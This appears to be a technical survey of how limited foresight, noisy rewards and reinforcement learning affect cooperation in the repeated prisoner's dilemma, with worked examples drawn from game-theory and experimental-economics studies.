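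Suppose instead that each planner expects the other to play grim trigger. Above the threshold, each then cooperates as long as both have cooperated. After any defection, each expects the other to defect forever and so defects as well. Both therefore do play grim trigger, as the other expected. Each planner's only mistake is to expect that it will soon defect itself, which it never does.

In 1998 the economist Ariel Rubinstein objected to models of this kind, asking how other players can know what someone will do later if that person doesn't know it himself. Lilico (2003) reports this objection in *Limited Foresight*, a doctoral thesis. Lilico accepts it and concludes that the window planner best suits problems with a single decision-maker who is unaware of the limit on his foresight.

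### Correct forecasts, including of oneself

Philippe Jehiel proposed a different kind of short-sighted player in *Limited horizon forecast in repeated alternate games* (1995). Players take turns to move, and each maximises its average payoff over a limited number of rounds. They know that the game continues beyond those rounds, and they correctly forecast the moves within them, including their own.

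Lilico gives an example with one decision-maker who sees one step ahead. At the first choice, going down pays 1 and ends the problem. Going up leads to a second choice, where up pays 2 and down pays 0. The decision-maker has learned from experience that he always goes down at the second choice, for reasons he can see only when he gets there. He therefore compares 1 with 0 and goes down at the start. A window planner would go up, expecting to collect the 2. A fully rational player would also go up, knowing that going down at the second choice leads to something better than the 2.

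The same change can be made in the running example. Suppose that both players use grim trigger and each correctly expects to go on cooperating if it cooperates now. It then expects R in each of the next n rounds after cooperating, and P after defecting. Cooperating is better when

T − R ≤ (R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ).

| Lookahead n | Threshold, running example | Threshold, payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
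| 1 | 0.50 | none is enough |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Unlimited | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The window planner needs only the patience shown in the bottom row, however far ahead it looks, because it expects a future T that it will never collect. A player who correctly predicts its own behavior expects to gain less from cooperating, so it needs more patience. Looking further ahead helps this player because it sees more of the punishment, but most of the benefit comes from the first two or three rounds of lookahead.

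Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, as it is for players with unlimited lookahead. Jehiel needed a further assumption to rule it out.

### Moods about the distant future

In Jehiel (2001), *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation*, each player forecasts the moves of the next n rounds and forms a view of its payoffs after that. This view depends on the player's state of mind, which varies at random. In a limited forecast equilibrium, the n-round forecasts are correct after every history. Jehiel finds that in such an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players may cooperate in every round and must cooperate in at least one.

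A toy version of the running example suggests how moods could have this effect. Suppose a forecast is a definite list of moves. It can be correct every time only if the player makes the same move in every mood. Each move must therefore be better than the alternative, measured within the window, by more than any swing in mood.

When both players always defect, that margin is small. A player who cooperates instead loses 1 in the current round, and the partner can't punish it further because the partner is already defecting. If an occasional hopeful mood adds more than 1 to the value the player places on cooperating, the player will try it, and the forecast of permanent defection will be wrong.

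Cooperation can have a larger margin, because a player who defects has more to lose. Grim trigger doesn't work here because it ends in permanent defection. Suppose that any departure from the agreed moves triggers two rounds of mutual defection, after which both players cooperate again. A departure during those two rounds restarts them. With n = 2, cooperating is better than defecting by 2(δ + δ²) − 1. Sticking to the punishment has an even larger margin because it leads back to cooperation.

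Let the player's mood change its view of what cooperating now will do to later payoffs by up to 0.2 per round in either direction, from the end of the window onward. In today's terms this swing is worth up to 0.2 × δⁿ⁺¹/(1 − δ). With n = 2 the comparison is:

| δ | Largest swing in mood | Margin for cooperation with two-round punishments | Margin for always defecting | Which survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
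| 0.80 | 0.51 | 1.88 | 1 | both |
| 0.90 | 1.46 | 2.42 | 1 | cooperation only |
| 0.95 | 3.43 | 2.71 | 1 | neither |

More patient players give more weight to the part of the future they foresee only vaguely, and at δ = 0.95 this form of cooperation also becomes unstable. The abstract of an earlier article, Jehiel (1998), *Repeated Games and Limited Forecasting*, also reports the surprising result that cooperation may be easier to sustain when players are not too patient, and may be easier to sustain than non-cooperation.

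In the toy version, cooperation is the only one of the two strategy pairs in equilibrium when players look far enough ahead to see enough of the punishment, but not so far that moods can no longer disturb permanent defection. At δ = 0.9, this happens with n between 2 and 5. A player with n = 1 sees only one round of the punishment, and neither pair is an equilibrium. With n = 6 or more, too little of the future remains vague for moods to matter, and permanent defection becomes an equilibrium again. These cut-offs depend on the toy version's assumed swing of 0.2 and are not part of Jehiel's theorem.

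The argument's weak point is where the players' moods come from. If players were never hopeful enough about the distant future to give up a payoff of 1 now, permanent defection would survive. The conclusion that limited foresight forces cooperation therefore depends as much on how players imagine the future as on how many rounds ahead they look.

Rubinstein raised a different objection, that players in Jehiel's approach take their own future moves as given although they surely have some control over them. Lilico replies with a proof that Jehiel's original concept is equivalent to one in which players choose their moves up to the horizon but disregard any plan they would later abandon. He admits that knowing which plans to disregard may be demanding, and proposes a refinement that requires less of this knowledge.

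Players could also learn correct forecasts from experience. *Learning to play limited forecast equilibria* (Jehiel, 1998) describes a simple learning process in which players occasionally make mistakes. As the mistakes become rarer, the process spends nearly all its time in limited forecast equilibria. This gives some support to the idea that players would learn to behave this way.

### Choosing how far to look

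One reason players may look only a few rounds ahead, even when they could look further, is that reasoning takes effort. Lilico models a player's reasoning as a finite automaton and deducts from the player's payoff for each state. He finds that even a simple two-stage problem is not worth solving completely once the deduction per state reaches 1/128 of what the player stands to lose by not looking ahead.

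In *Three steps ahead*, Heller (2015) credits Jehiel with showing that players with fixed, limited foresight cooperate in all but the first few rounds, and asks whether players would choose to have limited foresight. Heller argues that they might, even when looking further ahead takes no extra effort, because a player known to be short-sighted can be a better partner, and others may cooperate with it for longer.

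Heller's game ends at a random time, after many rounds on average. A player with foresight k learns the game's length when k rounds remain, counting the current one. Heller interprets this as the moment when the player realizes what the approaching end implies. Before the game, each player chooses its foresight, and longer foresight may subtract more from its payoff. Each player then sees the other's choice with probability p, independently of whether the other player sees its choice.

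In the equilibrium that Heller studies, some players have foresight 1 and the rest have foresight 3. They all play win-stay, lose-shift until they learn when the game will end. What happens next depends on their foresight:

- A one-step player defects only in the last round.
- A three-step player normally defects in the last two rounds.
- A three-step player who has seen that its partner is also a three-step player defects in the last three.

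Neither type can take over the population. In the running example, a three-step player gains 1 by defecting with two rounds left, when a one-step player still cooperates. But a one-step player does better against a three-step partner who has recognised it, because that partner cooperates for one more round. On average this advantage is worth R − P = 2 each time a three-step partner sees who it is facing. If three-step foresight costs f, the two types earn the same when

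(share of three-step players) × p × 2 = 1 − f.

When three-step players are more common than this, one-step players earn more and their share grows. When they are rarer, the reverse happens.

Two further temptations limit p. One faces a player with foresight 4 who sees that its partner has foresight 3. By defecting with four rounds left, the player gains 1 but loses the partner's help in the next round, worth b = 3, if the partner would have cooperated. The partner would have cooperated if it hadn't seen the player's foresight, which has probability 1 − p. Waiting is therefore better when 3(1 − p) > 1, so p must be below 2/3. If p is higher, players compete to look further ahead and defect earlier.

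The lower limit comes from a three-step player who doesn't know what kind of partner it has. Defecting with three rounds left gains 1, but loses help worth 3 in the next round if the partner is a one-step player. Waiting is better only if more than a third of the population are one-step players. When p is low, being recognised as short-sighted seldom brings any benefit, and there are too few of them. For any benefit b, with the cost of cooperating set at 1, Heller's full condition is

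b(1 − f)/(b − 1)² < p < (b − 1)/b, with f < 1/b.

In the running example this becomes 0.75(1 − f) < p < 0.67. No value of p satisfies it if foresight carries no penalty. The penalty f must lie between 1/9 and 1/3 of a point for the whole game. With f = 1/4 and p = 0.6, 37.5% of players look one step ahead and 62.5% look three. A larger benefit allows a much wider range of p. With b = 5 and no penalty for foresight, any p between 0.31 and 0.8 satisfies the condition, and at p = 0.5 the population splits evenly.

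Heller proves that if everybody makes occasional mistakes, this mixture is evolutionarily stable, meaning roughly that a small group of players with a different strategy would earn less and die out. A population of one-step players who always defect is also stable, as are many populations that alternate between cooperating and defecting. But if b is above 3 and some mild conditions on costs hold, the mixture is the only stable outcome in which players cooperate early in the game with anyone who has not defected. When p lies outside the limits, no such outcome exists.

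Always defecting is stable only in a weak sense when games are long. Let δ be the chance of another round. In the running example, players who use win-stay, lose-shift can invade a population of defectors once their share reaches (1 − δ)/2, which is one player in 200 when δ = 0.99.

In this setting, more foresight is bad for the group. If every player had foresight k, they would all defect in the last k rounds, and each additional step of foresight would lower everyone's score by 2 points. But a single player who looked one step further than the rest would gain 1 point by defecting first. The one-step players restrain this competition to look further ahead, but only if others can recognise them fairly often.

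Heller cites experiments by Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker in which people playing ten-round games usually began defecting only in the last four rounds. He reads related work as evidence that limited foresight is the main cause. The first-round results of Embrey and colleagues fit this reading less well. Late defection is consistent with both limited foresight and players guessing when their partner will stop cooperating.

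Players often can't observe each other's foresight and have to infer it from moves. Rampal (2022), in *Limited Foresight Equilibrium*, models this for games of fixed length in which players move one at a time and see every earlier move. Each player sees a certain number of stages ahead, is unsure how far its opponents see, and revises its beliefs about them as the game goes on. Rampal shows that the model can account for experimental results in the centipede game, where two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or let a shared pot grow. Under backward induction, the first player should stop immediately, but people rarely do. The model doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, where players move simultaneously, but its account of how players might learn whom they are facing is more realistic than Heller's, in which they receive a single signal before the game.

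### How far ahead do people look?

Backhaus and Breitmoser (2021), in *Inequity Aversion and Limited Foresight in the Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, tried to infer people's foresight from their decisions. They re-analysed 12 experiments on games with a random end, which covered 32 combinations of payoffs and δ and included more than 1,900 subjects and almost 145,000 decisions. They described each strategy by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

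The subjects fell into three types. Defectors almost always defect. Strong cooperators usually cooperate in the first round, and cautious cooperators do so less than half the time. After that, the two cooperative types behave alike. Averaged over all types, experienced subjects cooperated 97% of the time after mutual cooperation and 4% after mutual defection. When only one player had cooperated, that player cooperated again 33% of the time, and the other switched to cooperation 38% of the time.

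The share of each type depends strongly on δ, but the cooperative types' behavior after the first round hardly depends on it. They keep cooperating after mutual cooperation even in games where mutual cooperation cannot be an equilibrium between players who care only about money. No belief about the partner's strategy could justify this for such players, so Backhaus and Breitmoser looked for other motives.

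They assumed that people weigh the next round by δˣ instead of δ, and estimated x. If x is 1, people discount the future as the experiment prescribes, and if x is large, they ignore the future. The estimate reached 100, the highest value they allowed. At δ = 0.9, this gives the next round a weight of about 0.00003, which is effectively a lookahead of n = 0.

Players with no lookahead would defect if they cared only about their own payoff. The estimates suggest that they also dislike inequality. In the best-fitting version, a player subtracts 0.82 points for each point by which it is ahead of its partner and 0.14 for each point by which it is behind. In the running example the gap between a defector and a cooperator is 4 points, so the player perceives these payoffs:

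| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1.56 |
| Defect | −0.28 | 0 |

Cooperating is now the best reply to cooperation, and defecting is the best reply to defection, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of a single round whatever the value of δ. In another equilibrium, each player cooperates with probability 0.41. Backhaus and Breitmoser suggest that players expect the cooperative equilibrium if both cooperated in the last round, the defecting equilibrium if both defected, and the randomising equilibrium after any other outcome. Each player also believes that the partner is of the same type.

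To compare explanations, they scored each one on a scale where 0% means predicting every choice by a coin toss and 100% means knowing each cooperative type's actual strategy in every experiment. The percentages below come from their published scores for experienced players, still under the assumption that players expect partners like themselves.

| Motive | Future weighted as the experiment prescribes | Weight of the future estimated |
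|---|---|---|
| Own money only | 21% | 21% |
| Aversion to inequality | 74% | 93% |
| Altruism | – | 88% |
| Conditional cooperation | – | 78% |
| Reciprocal fairness | – | 74% |

A fit of 93% with four parameters is impressive, but it measures how well the model reproduces average strategies, leaving out the defectors. It doesn't mean that the model predicts 93% of individual choices. Letting players ignore the future improves the fit only if the model also assumes that they dislike inequality. The ranking of motives is less certain than it looks in the table, because altruism fits as well as aversion to inequality when the parameters can differ between experiments.

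The estimated weights are odd if they describe feelings about inequality, because economists usually assume that people mind being behind more than being ahead. The penalty for being ahead may instead reflect the cooperation that a defector is about to lose. Backhaus and Breitmoser say that the values players attach to an outcome implicitly include what they expect to follow from it. In that case, people may have learned which outcomes lead to good results and no longer need to calculate ahead. A lookahead of zero would then describe how they choose, without implying that they are indifferent to the future.

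Other studies point to different explanations. *Who cooperates in repeated games* (2013) found that aversion to inequality explained none of the common strategies better than a desire for money did. Backhaus and Breitmoser reply that it considered only strategies without randomisation and did not allow for limited foresight. *Cooperation, but no reciprocity* (Breitmoser, 2013) had already shown that the observed pattern of cooperating, defecting or randomising according to the last outcome can be an equilibrium between ordinary forward-looking players when δ is high enough. Limited foresight would then be unnecessary to explain cooperation in those games, but this equilibrium can't explain cooperation in games where δ is too low.

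Backhaus and Breitmoser have since put more weight on habit. In a working paper, *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022), they liken people to automata who pick one of three ready-made strategies to suit the game and then hardly adjust it. In the published version (2026), they confirm the three types and conclude that expected payoffs have little effect on what cooperators do after the first round.

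In the experiment by Duffy and colleagues, three-quarters of the students cooperated with a computer at δ = 0.7, but only a tenth did at δ = 0.1. Guilt is unlikely to explain this cooperation, since few people would feel guilty about earning more than a computer. The students must have given the future some weight when they chose their first move, which is hard to reconcile with a lookahead of zero in every round. Together with the insensitivity of later-round choices to payoffs, this suggests that people think ahead mainly when a game begins and then follow a routine.

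## Players who see only noisy rewards

So far, every player could see what its partner did. But often a player sees only its own reward, which depends partly on luck. A firm whose sales fall, for example, cannot tell whether a rival has secretly cut prices or demand has dropped. In the donation game, help might sometimes fail to arrive, and a player whose partner gave nothing might do well anyway. A bad round is evidence of defection but not proof, so a player who punishes every bad round will sometimes punish a cooperator.

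### False alarms

In the simplest case, both players see the same evidence, such as a market price. Suppose an alarm sounds with probability f after a round in which both cooperated, and with a higher probability d after a round in which one of them defected. Under grim trigger, the players cooperate until the first alarm, then defect forever.

Let V be the value of this arrangement before any alarm has sounded. In the running example permanent defection is worth nothing, so V = R + δ(1 − f)V, which gives V = R/(1 − δ(1 − f)). A player who defects once gets T + δ(1 − d)V instead. Comparing the two, and allowing for any value of P, cooperating is at least as good when

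T − R ≤ δ(d − f)(R − P)/(1 − δ(1 − f)).

With f = 0 and d = 1 this is the original grim-trigger condition. Noise weakens the incentive in two ways. Defecting raises the chance of punishment only by d − f, because a cooperator runs some risk of it too. False alarms also shorten the relationship, so a defector has less to lose. In the running example the condition becomes

δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2d − 3f).

If f = 0.1 and d = 0.9, the threshold rises from 1/3 to 0.4. If d is at most 1.5f, no amount of patience is enough.

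The threshold is still low at 0.4, but the false alarms affect the payoff far more. At δ = 0.9, they cut the value of cooperation from 20 to 10.5, because an alarm ends cooperation after ten rounds on average even though nobody has defected.

### How long to punish

Suppose instead that both players defect for a fixed number of rounds after an alarm and then cooperate again. For the same f and d:

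| Rounds of punishment | Patience needed | Value of cooperating at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 18.3 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 16.1 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 12.6 |
| For ever | 0.40 | 10.5 |

When rewards are noisy, players regularly have to carry out their punishments, so they do best with the mildest punishment that still deters defection. For players with δ = 0.9, that punishment lasts one round. Without noise, a harsh punishment does not reduce their payoffs, because they never have to carry it out.

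Even the best punishment scheme reduces what cooperators earn. Defecting gains 1 and raises the chance of punishment by 0.8, so to deter it, each punishment must reduce a player's payoff by at least 1.25. Cooperators trigger punishment in one round out of ten, which lowers their average payoff by at least 0.125 per round. They can therefore average at most 1.875 per round instead of 2, however patient they are.

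Greater patience and shorter rounds both raise δ, but they have the same effect only when there is no noise. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce found in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (1991) that, with noise, a lower interest rate always increases the possibilities for cooperation. When the interest rate is already small, letting players change their moves more often reduces those possibilities, and so does reporting the accumulated evidence sooner. A likely reason is that players who judge each other over short periods act on weaker evidence.

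People seem to discover the value of mild punishment on their own. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had subjects play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which chance sometimes altered their chosen move. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies were lenient, meaning they did not retaliate for a first defection. Many were also forgiving, and tried to return to cooperation after punishing.

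### When nobody knows δ exactly

The mildest sufficient punishment depends on δ, which players may know only roughly. Cavounidis and colleagues therefore ask which pairs of strategies remain in equilibrium at every δ above some level. They call such a pair a Blackwell equilibrium, after a criterion that David Blackwell proposed in 1962 for single decision-makers. Both grim trigger and the one-round punishment qualify in the example above, since each sustains an equilibrium at every δ above its threshold.

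Strategies that rely on chance do not qualify. Cavounidis and colleagues illustrate this with a game that has the running example's payoffs but a much less accurate alarm, which sounds with probability 0.1 after mutual cooperation, 0.2 after one defection and 0.9 after two. By the reasoning above, each punishment must now reduce a player's payoff by 10, and patient players can average only 1 per round. They can raise this to 1.04 if each defects at random in about 5% of rounds. These occasional defections make the alarm a better detector, because a player's defection raises the chance of an alarm from 0.2 to 0.9 when the partner is also defecting.

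But a player will randomise only if cooperating and defecting are worth exactly the same to it. The difference in value is a sum with one term per round, weighted by 1, δ, δ² and so on. This sum can equal zero over a whole range of δ only if every term is zero. In the running example the first term, today's gain from defecting, is 1. So the players can make the two moves equally valuable at one value of δ, but that equality fails at nearby values.

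Cavounidis and colleagues prove that, in almost all games where players share noisy evidence but have no shared randomising device, a Blackwell equilibrium uses only moves chosen without randomising or equilibria of the one-shot game. Much cooperation is still possible, because a version of the folk theorem holds if the evidence is detailed enough to distinguish one player's deviations from another's and a technical condition is met.

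### Private evidence

Cooperation is much harder to sustain when each player sees only its own reward. Suppose both players intend to use grim trigger, and one of them gets a bad reward in round 1. Jehiel and Samuelson (2021), in *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation*, explain why this player will not punish its partner. It believes that its partner uses grim trigger and therefore cooperated in round 1, so it attributes the bad reward to chance. The partner probably got a good reward and will keep cooperating, so punishing would only start a conflict. But if players ignore a bad reward in round 1, each can defect in that round without being punished, and grim trigger is no longer an equilibrium. This is true however accurately the rewards reflect the partner's action, as long as they don't reflect it perfectly.

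Theorists usually solve this problem with randomisation. If players sometimes defect in round 1, a bad reward may indicate real defection. Another type of solution keeps each player always indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so they have no reason not to punish. Both types require exact indifference, which fails when δ is uncertain. This explains the opening section's result that permanent defection is the only Blackwell equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma with private, independent signals.

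Compte and Postlewaite (2010), in *Plausible Cooperation*, also object that the standard solutions rely on complicated, finely tuned strategies, which a slight change in payoffs or in the reliability of the signals can upset. To work out these strategies, players would need to know how their own moves affect their partner's signals, which they never observe. Learning the strategies by experience is hardly more realistic, because a strategy has to cover every possible history. If a couple take turns to cook and each cook either makes an effort or doesn't, there are about a billion possible histories after a month.

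### Two moods and a reset

Compte and Postlewaite's players cannot keep track of histories. Each is in one of two mental states, normal or upset, and chooses only what to do in each state. That leaves four strategies, few enough for a player to try them all and see which does best.

The players do not control their moods. In every round, each receives a private signal about the partner's move, and this signal is correct with probability p. A shared reset signal also arrives with probability q. A normal player becomes upset after a bad signal unless the reset arrives at the same time. An upset player stays upset until the next reset, which returns both players to normal. Without the reset, both players would eventually become upset and remain so.

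The cooperative strategy is to cooperate when normal and defect when upset. Players are perfectly patient and compare long-run averages. For p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, the formulas give these payoffs in the running example against a partner who uses the cooperative strategy:

| A player's own strategy | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|
| Cooperate when normal, defect when upset | 1.48 |
| Always cooperate | 1.43 |
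| Always defect | 0.97 |
| Defect when normal, cooperate when upset | 0.49 |

The cooperative strategy is the best reply to itself, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium among players limited to these four strategies. Always defecting is also an equilibrium, and Compte and Postlewaite do not settle which equilibrium the players will reach.

Whether cooperation is an equilibrium depends on the ratio c/(b − c), which is 1/2 in the running example. If the ratio is too high, always defecting pays better. If it is too low, punishing isn't worthwhile, because an upset player loses little by continuing to cooperate and may avoid a breakdown. Writing μ for (1 − q)/q, the two limits are

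upper limit = μ(2p − 1)/(1 + μ(1 − p²)),

lower limit = upper limit × p/(1 + pμ).

These limits are compatible for any p above 1/2. The fourth strategy in the table adds no restriction if q is at most about 0.4.

For p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, the ratio must be between 0.38 and 1.29. If c = 1, the benefit b must be between about 1.8 and 3.7. Making help more valuable can therefore prevent cooperation, because players become too reluctant to punish.

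More accurate signals can also prevent cooperation. At q = 0.3, the running example supports cooperation only when p is between about 0.73 and 0.95. A partner with accurate signals is almost certain to notice a mistaken punishment and become upset, so the mistake lowers the punisher's payoff more. At p = 0.99, always cooperating earns 1.932 per round and the cooperative strategy earns 1.925. This small difference is enough to make players stop punishing, and defecting then earns more than cooperating. More frequent resets solve the problem by shortening each breakdown. When signals are nearly perfect, cooperation in the running example requires q between 1/2 and 2/3.

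This equilibrium depends on the players' poor memory. Suppose a player receives a bad signal just after a reset. If it could remember the reset, it would know that its partner had cooperated and was probably still in a normal mood. At p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, ignoring the signal would earn it 4.3 points on average before the next reset, compared with 2.9 for becoming upset and defecting. But an upset player in the model doesn't know how long it has been upset. In 82% of the rounds in which a player is upset, its partner is upset too, which makes defecting worthwhile. Limited memory thus solves the problem that made grim trigger fail, but the problem would return if a player remembered slightly more.

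Compte and Postlewaite acknowledge that allowing more strategies narrows the range in which any one of them is an equilibrium. They defend fixed moods as a fact of psychology, citing an experiment in which a stranger insulted students at the University of Michigan. Stress hormones and testosterone rose in students from the American South, who then behaved more aggressively, while those from the North reacted much less. This is reasonable evidence that people do not choose to become upset, but it is little evidence about whether they forget why they are upset, which matters more for the equilibrium.

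Some natural moods do not support cooperation. If a good signal makes an upset player normal again, the cooperative strategy becomes tit-for-tat. Two such players average 1 point per round in the running example, however accurate their signals, because one mistake starts a long series of retaliations. At p = 0.9, a player who always cooperates against a tit-for-tat partner averages 1.7. Always defecting is the only equilibrium, except at a single value of p.

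The shared reset is convenient but unnecessary. Private, independent resets fail when signals are nearly perfect, because two upset players must both reset in the same round. With q = 0.1 that takes 100 rounds on average, whereas a player who keeps cooperating waits only 10 rounds for its partner, so nobody wants to punish. It works better if players are slower to become upset and quicker to recover. In the running example with p = 0.99, cooperation is an equilibrium without any shared signal if a bad signal upsets a player only 10% of the time, a good signal restores an upset player 90% of the time, and upset players also recover unprompted 10% of the time.

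Another remedy is for one player, the leader, to cooperate first after a breakdown. When signals are nearly perfect, c/(b − c) must be above 3 for the leader to wait for its own recovery before cooperating, so this remedy does not work in the running example.

### Learning from other people's games

Jehiel and Samuelson also rely on coarse memory, but their players form expectations from a record of earlier games. The record lists moves without the signals behind them. Players sort the histories into clean ones, in which nobody has defected, and dirty ones, in which somebody has. They then work out how often people cooperated after clean histories (x) and after dirty ones (y).

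In the running example, cooperating now costs 1. A player thinks that it keeps the history clean with probability x, in which case the partner will provide help worth 3 with probability x next round instead of y. Some cooperation is therefore possible in equilibrium when

3δx(x − y) ≥ 1.

When x = 1 and y = 0, this is the usual threshold of 1/3. The record also includes short-lived games in which players defect at once, so x is below 1 and players need more patience.

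Cooperation can survive even if signals contain no information. Partners then cannot react to a defection, but in the record defections are usually followed by more defections, and players mistake this correlation for cause and effect. If δ = 0.9 and one recorded game in twenty lasts a single round, players in the running example can cooperate for as many as 188 rounds, far longer than most games last. This extreme case, which Jehiel and Samuelson do not offer as realistic, shows how an equilibrium can depend on a false belief. A player who defected once would not discover the mistake, because its signals would not reveal whether the partner had reacted.

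### Judging a partner by average reward

Two researchers at Facebook proposed a simpler use of noisy rewards for artificial agents. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, designed an agent that cooperates while its average reward is above a threshold and defects while it is below. The threshold lies between the average reward when both players cooperate and the average when the agent cooperates with a defector:

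threshold = (1 − α) × (average with a cooperator) + α × (average with a defector).

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is. In the running example the two averages are 2 and −1, so with α = 0.05 the threshold is 1.85.

The method applies to games in which cooperation takes many moves. It assumes that the game is reward-ergodic, meaning that any pair of policies leads to a definite long-run average reward wherever the game starts. This excludes games in which an early mistake does permanent damage. Cooperative policies must also be exchangeable, so that any cooperative policy for one player works with any cooperative policy for the other. Choosing which side of the road to drive on would fail this condition, because driving on the left works only if the other driver does the same. The agent also needs a defecting policy that forms an equilibrium with the partner's, gives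 both players less reward than cooperation, and never lowers the agent's reward when it uses that policy some of the time against a cooperator.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two long-run guarantees. If the partner always cooperates, both players' average rewards approach those of full cooperation. If the partner's policy keeps the agent's average reward below the threshold, the partner earns no more than it would from mutual defection. Cooperating is therefore a better reply to this agent than outright defection.

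Always cooperating is not quite the best reply to this agent, because the agent tolerates small losses. In the running example, a partner who defects in just under 5% of rounds keeps the agent's average payoff above 1.85 and earns nearly 2.05 itself. The first guarantee also does not cover a partner who uses the same rule. If both agents' averages fell well below their thresholds at the same time, both would defect and their averages would keep falling.

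Averaging removes noise slowly. Suppose luck typically moves each reward up or down by 3 points. An outright defector would be fairly obvious after ten rounds, but the typical error in the average takes 400 rounds to shrink to 0.15, the gap between full cooperation and the threshold. For games of limited length, Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore simulated many games between cooperators and based the threshold on the poorer results, so that ordinary bad luck would seldom provoke the agent.

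They trained some small neural networks to maximize their own score, which produced defecting policies, and others to maximize both players' scores, which produced cooperative ones. In a game called Fishery, two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. A young fish is worth 1 point, or 3 if an agent lets it swim across and mature. Agents trained selfishly caught everything. Agents using the threshold rule cooperated with cooperators and quickly limited their losses against defectors.

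The other main test used a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2, so together they do best by never scoring. The comparison method was approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), developed earlier by the same researchers. It estimates how much the partner stands to gain from each uncooperative move and defects for long enough to cancel that gain. In a riskier version, the opponent lost 20 points with probability 0.1 instead of 2 points every time.

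| Game | Strategy | Score against a copy of itself | Score against a defector, relative to defecting | Partner's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Always cooperate | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 |
| Standard | Threshold rule | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Standard | amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky | Threshold rule | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky | amTFT | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In the standard game, the threshold rule did at least as well as amTFT with much less computation. In the risky game, however, a partner gained 5.7 points by defecting against an agent that used the rule. Each point scored caused the same expected loss in both games, but a defector in the risky game had a 53% chance of scoring six times before the agent lost anything. By the time the agent's average fell, much of the 1,000-step game was over. An agent that judges its partner's moves directly can respond before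 it loses anything, but it has to see those moves and predict their effects.

Judging by outcomes can also be unfair. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe an experiment by Fiery Cushman and colleagues in which one person divides money by choosing between two dice, one that usually gives an even split and one that usually gives an uneven split. A player using the threshold rule would blame someone who chose the first die but rolled an uneven split. People behave similarly, responding more to the result of the throw than to the choice of die.

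Players use information about intentions when they have it. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2013), in *It's the thought that counts*, found more cooperation in noisy repeated games when players could see the move their partner had intended. Evans and Sesmero (2022), in *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that players cooperate less when noisy payoffs leave them to guess at each other's moves.

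Besides causing mistaken suspicion, noisy rewards make cooperation harder to learn. In an experiment by Bereby-Meyer and Roth, players were much worse at learning to cooperate when payoffs were noisy, even though they could see each other's past moves perfectly. Random rewards slow learning in general, and the effect compounds in a repeated game because each player gains less from cooperating while the other is also slow to learn it.

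## Agents that learn from their own rewards

Unlike the players in the earlier sections, an agent that learns by trial and error starts without knowing the payoffs or having any idea of its partner's strategy. It tries its moves, observes what it earns, and comes to favour the moves that have earned the most. If δ is high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium, such agents may keep cooperating once they have learned to. Whether they learn to depends on where they start, how much they explore and how noisy their experience is.

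### Q-learning with one round of memory

The usual model of such an agent is Q-learning. An agent with one round of memory distinguishes four situations, according to what each player did in the last round. In each situation it has one estimate of the value of cooperating and one of the value of defecting, which makes a table of eight numbers. Each number estimates the discounted total that the agent will earn if it makes that move now and its highest-rated moves afterwards. After every round, the agent revises the estimate for the situation it was in and the move it made:

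new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + δ × highest estimate in the new situation − old estimate).

The step size α, between 0 and 1, determines how far one round can shift an estimate. In *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) describe a small α as retaining more of the agent's past experience. Suppose that δ = 0.9, α = 0.1, and the agent's highest estimate after mutual defection is 5, for defecting again. If both players defect again and the agent gets 0, the reward plus the discounted best estimate is 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The estimate moves a tenth of the way from 5 to 4.5, so it falls to 4.95.

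The agent usually makes the move it rates highest, but with probability ξ, the exploration rate, it makes the other one. Otherwise it might never discover that a move it rates poorly has become the better one. The agent treats its partner as part of its surroundings, without modeling it, so if the partner is also learning, those surroundings keep changing.

### Which rules survive learning

The highest-rated moves in the table form a rule, such as grim trigger or win-stay, lose-shift. Geng and colleagues worked out which rules two learners can settle on. Suppose both tables contain the correct values for a rule when the partner follows the same rule except when exploring. If the prescribed move is strictly better than the alternative in all four situations, the rule is stable, meaning the tables recover from small disturbances. Such disturbances don't change the ranking of the moves, so neither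 agent changes its behaviour. Each therefore faces a fixed problem, and its estimates return to their correct values. If the prescribed move is worse in even one situation, the agents cannot settle on the rule.

This test is stricter than Nash equilibrium because it covers situations that arise only through exploration. When exploration is very rare, the conditions can be worked out by hand.

For grim trigger, the comparison after mutual cooperation is the same as for fully rational players, so the threshold is also δ > c/b, where c/b is 1/3 in the running example. After any other outcome, the partner will defect from then on, so cooperating would only lose c.

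Win-stay, lose-shift punishes for a single round, after which both players cooperate again. Only two rounds therefore matter. Cooperating in both earns (b − c)(1 + δ), and defecting earns b followed by nothing. Cooperating is better when

δ > c/(b − c),

which is 1/2 in the running example. The same comparison applies after mutual defection. If the players made different moves last round, the partner is about to defect, and defecting along with it brings both back to cooperation.

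Tit-for-tat fails the test at every value of δ. Against a partner who copies the agent's last move, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by c now and raises it by b in the next round, whatever happened before. So cooperating is worthwhile in all four situations or in none, but tit-for-tat cooperates in only two. Always cooperating also fails, while always defecting passes at every δ.

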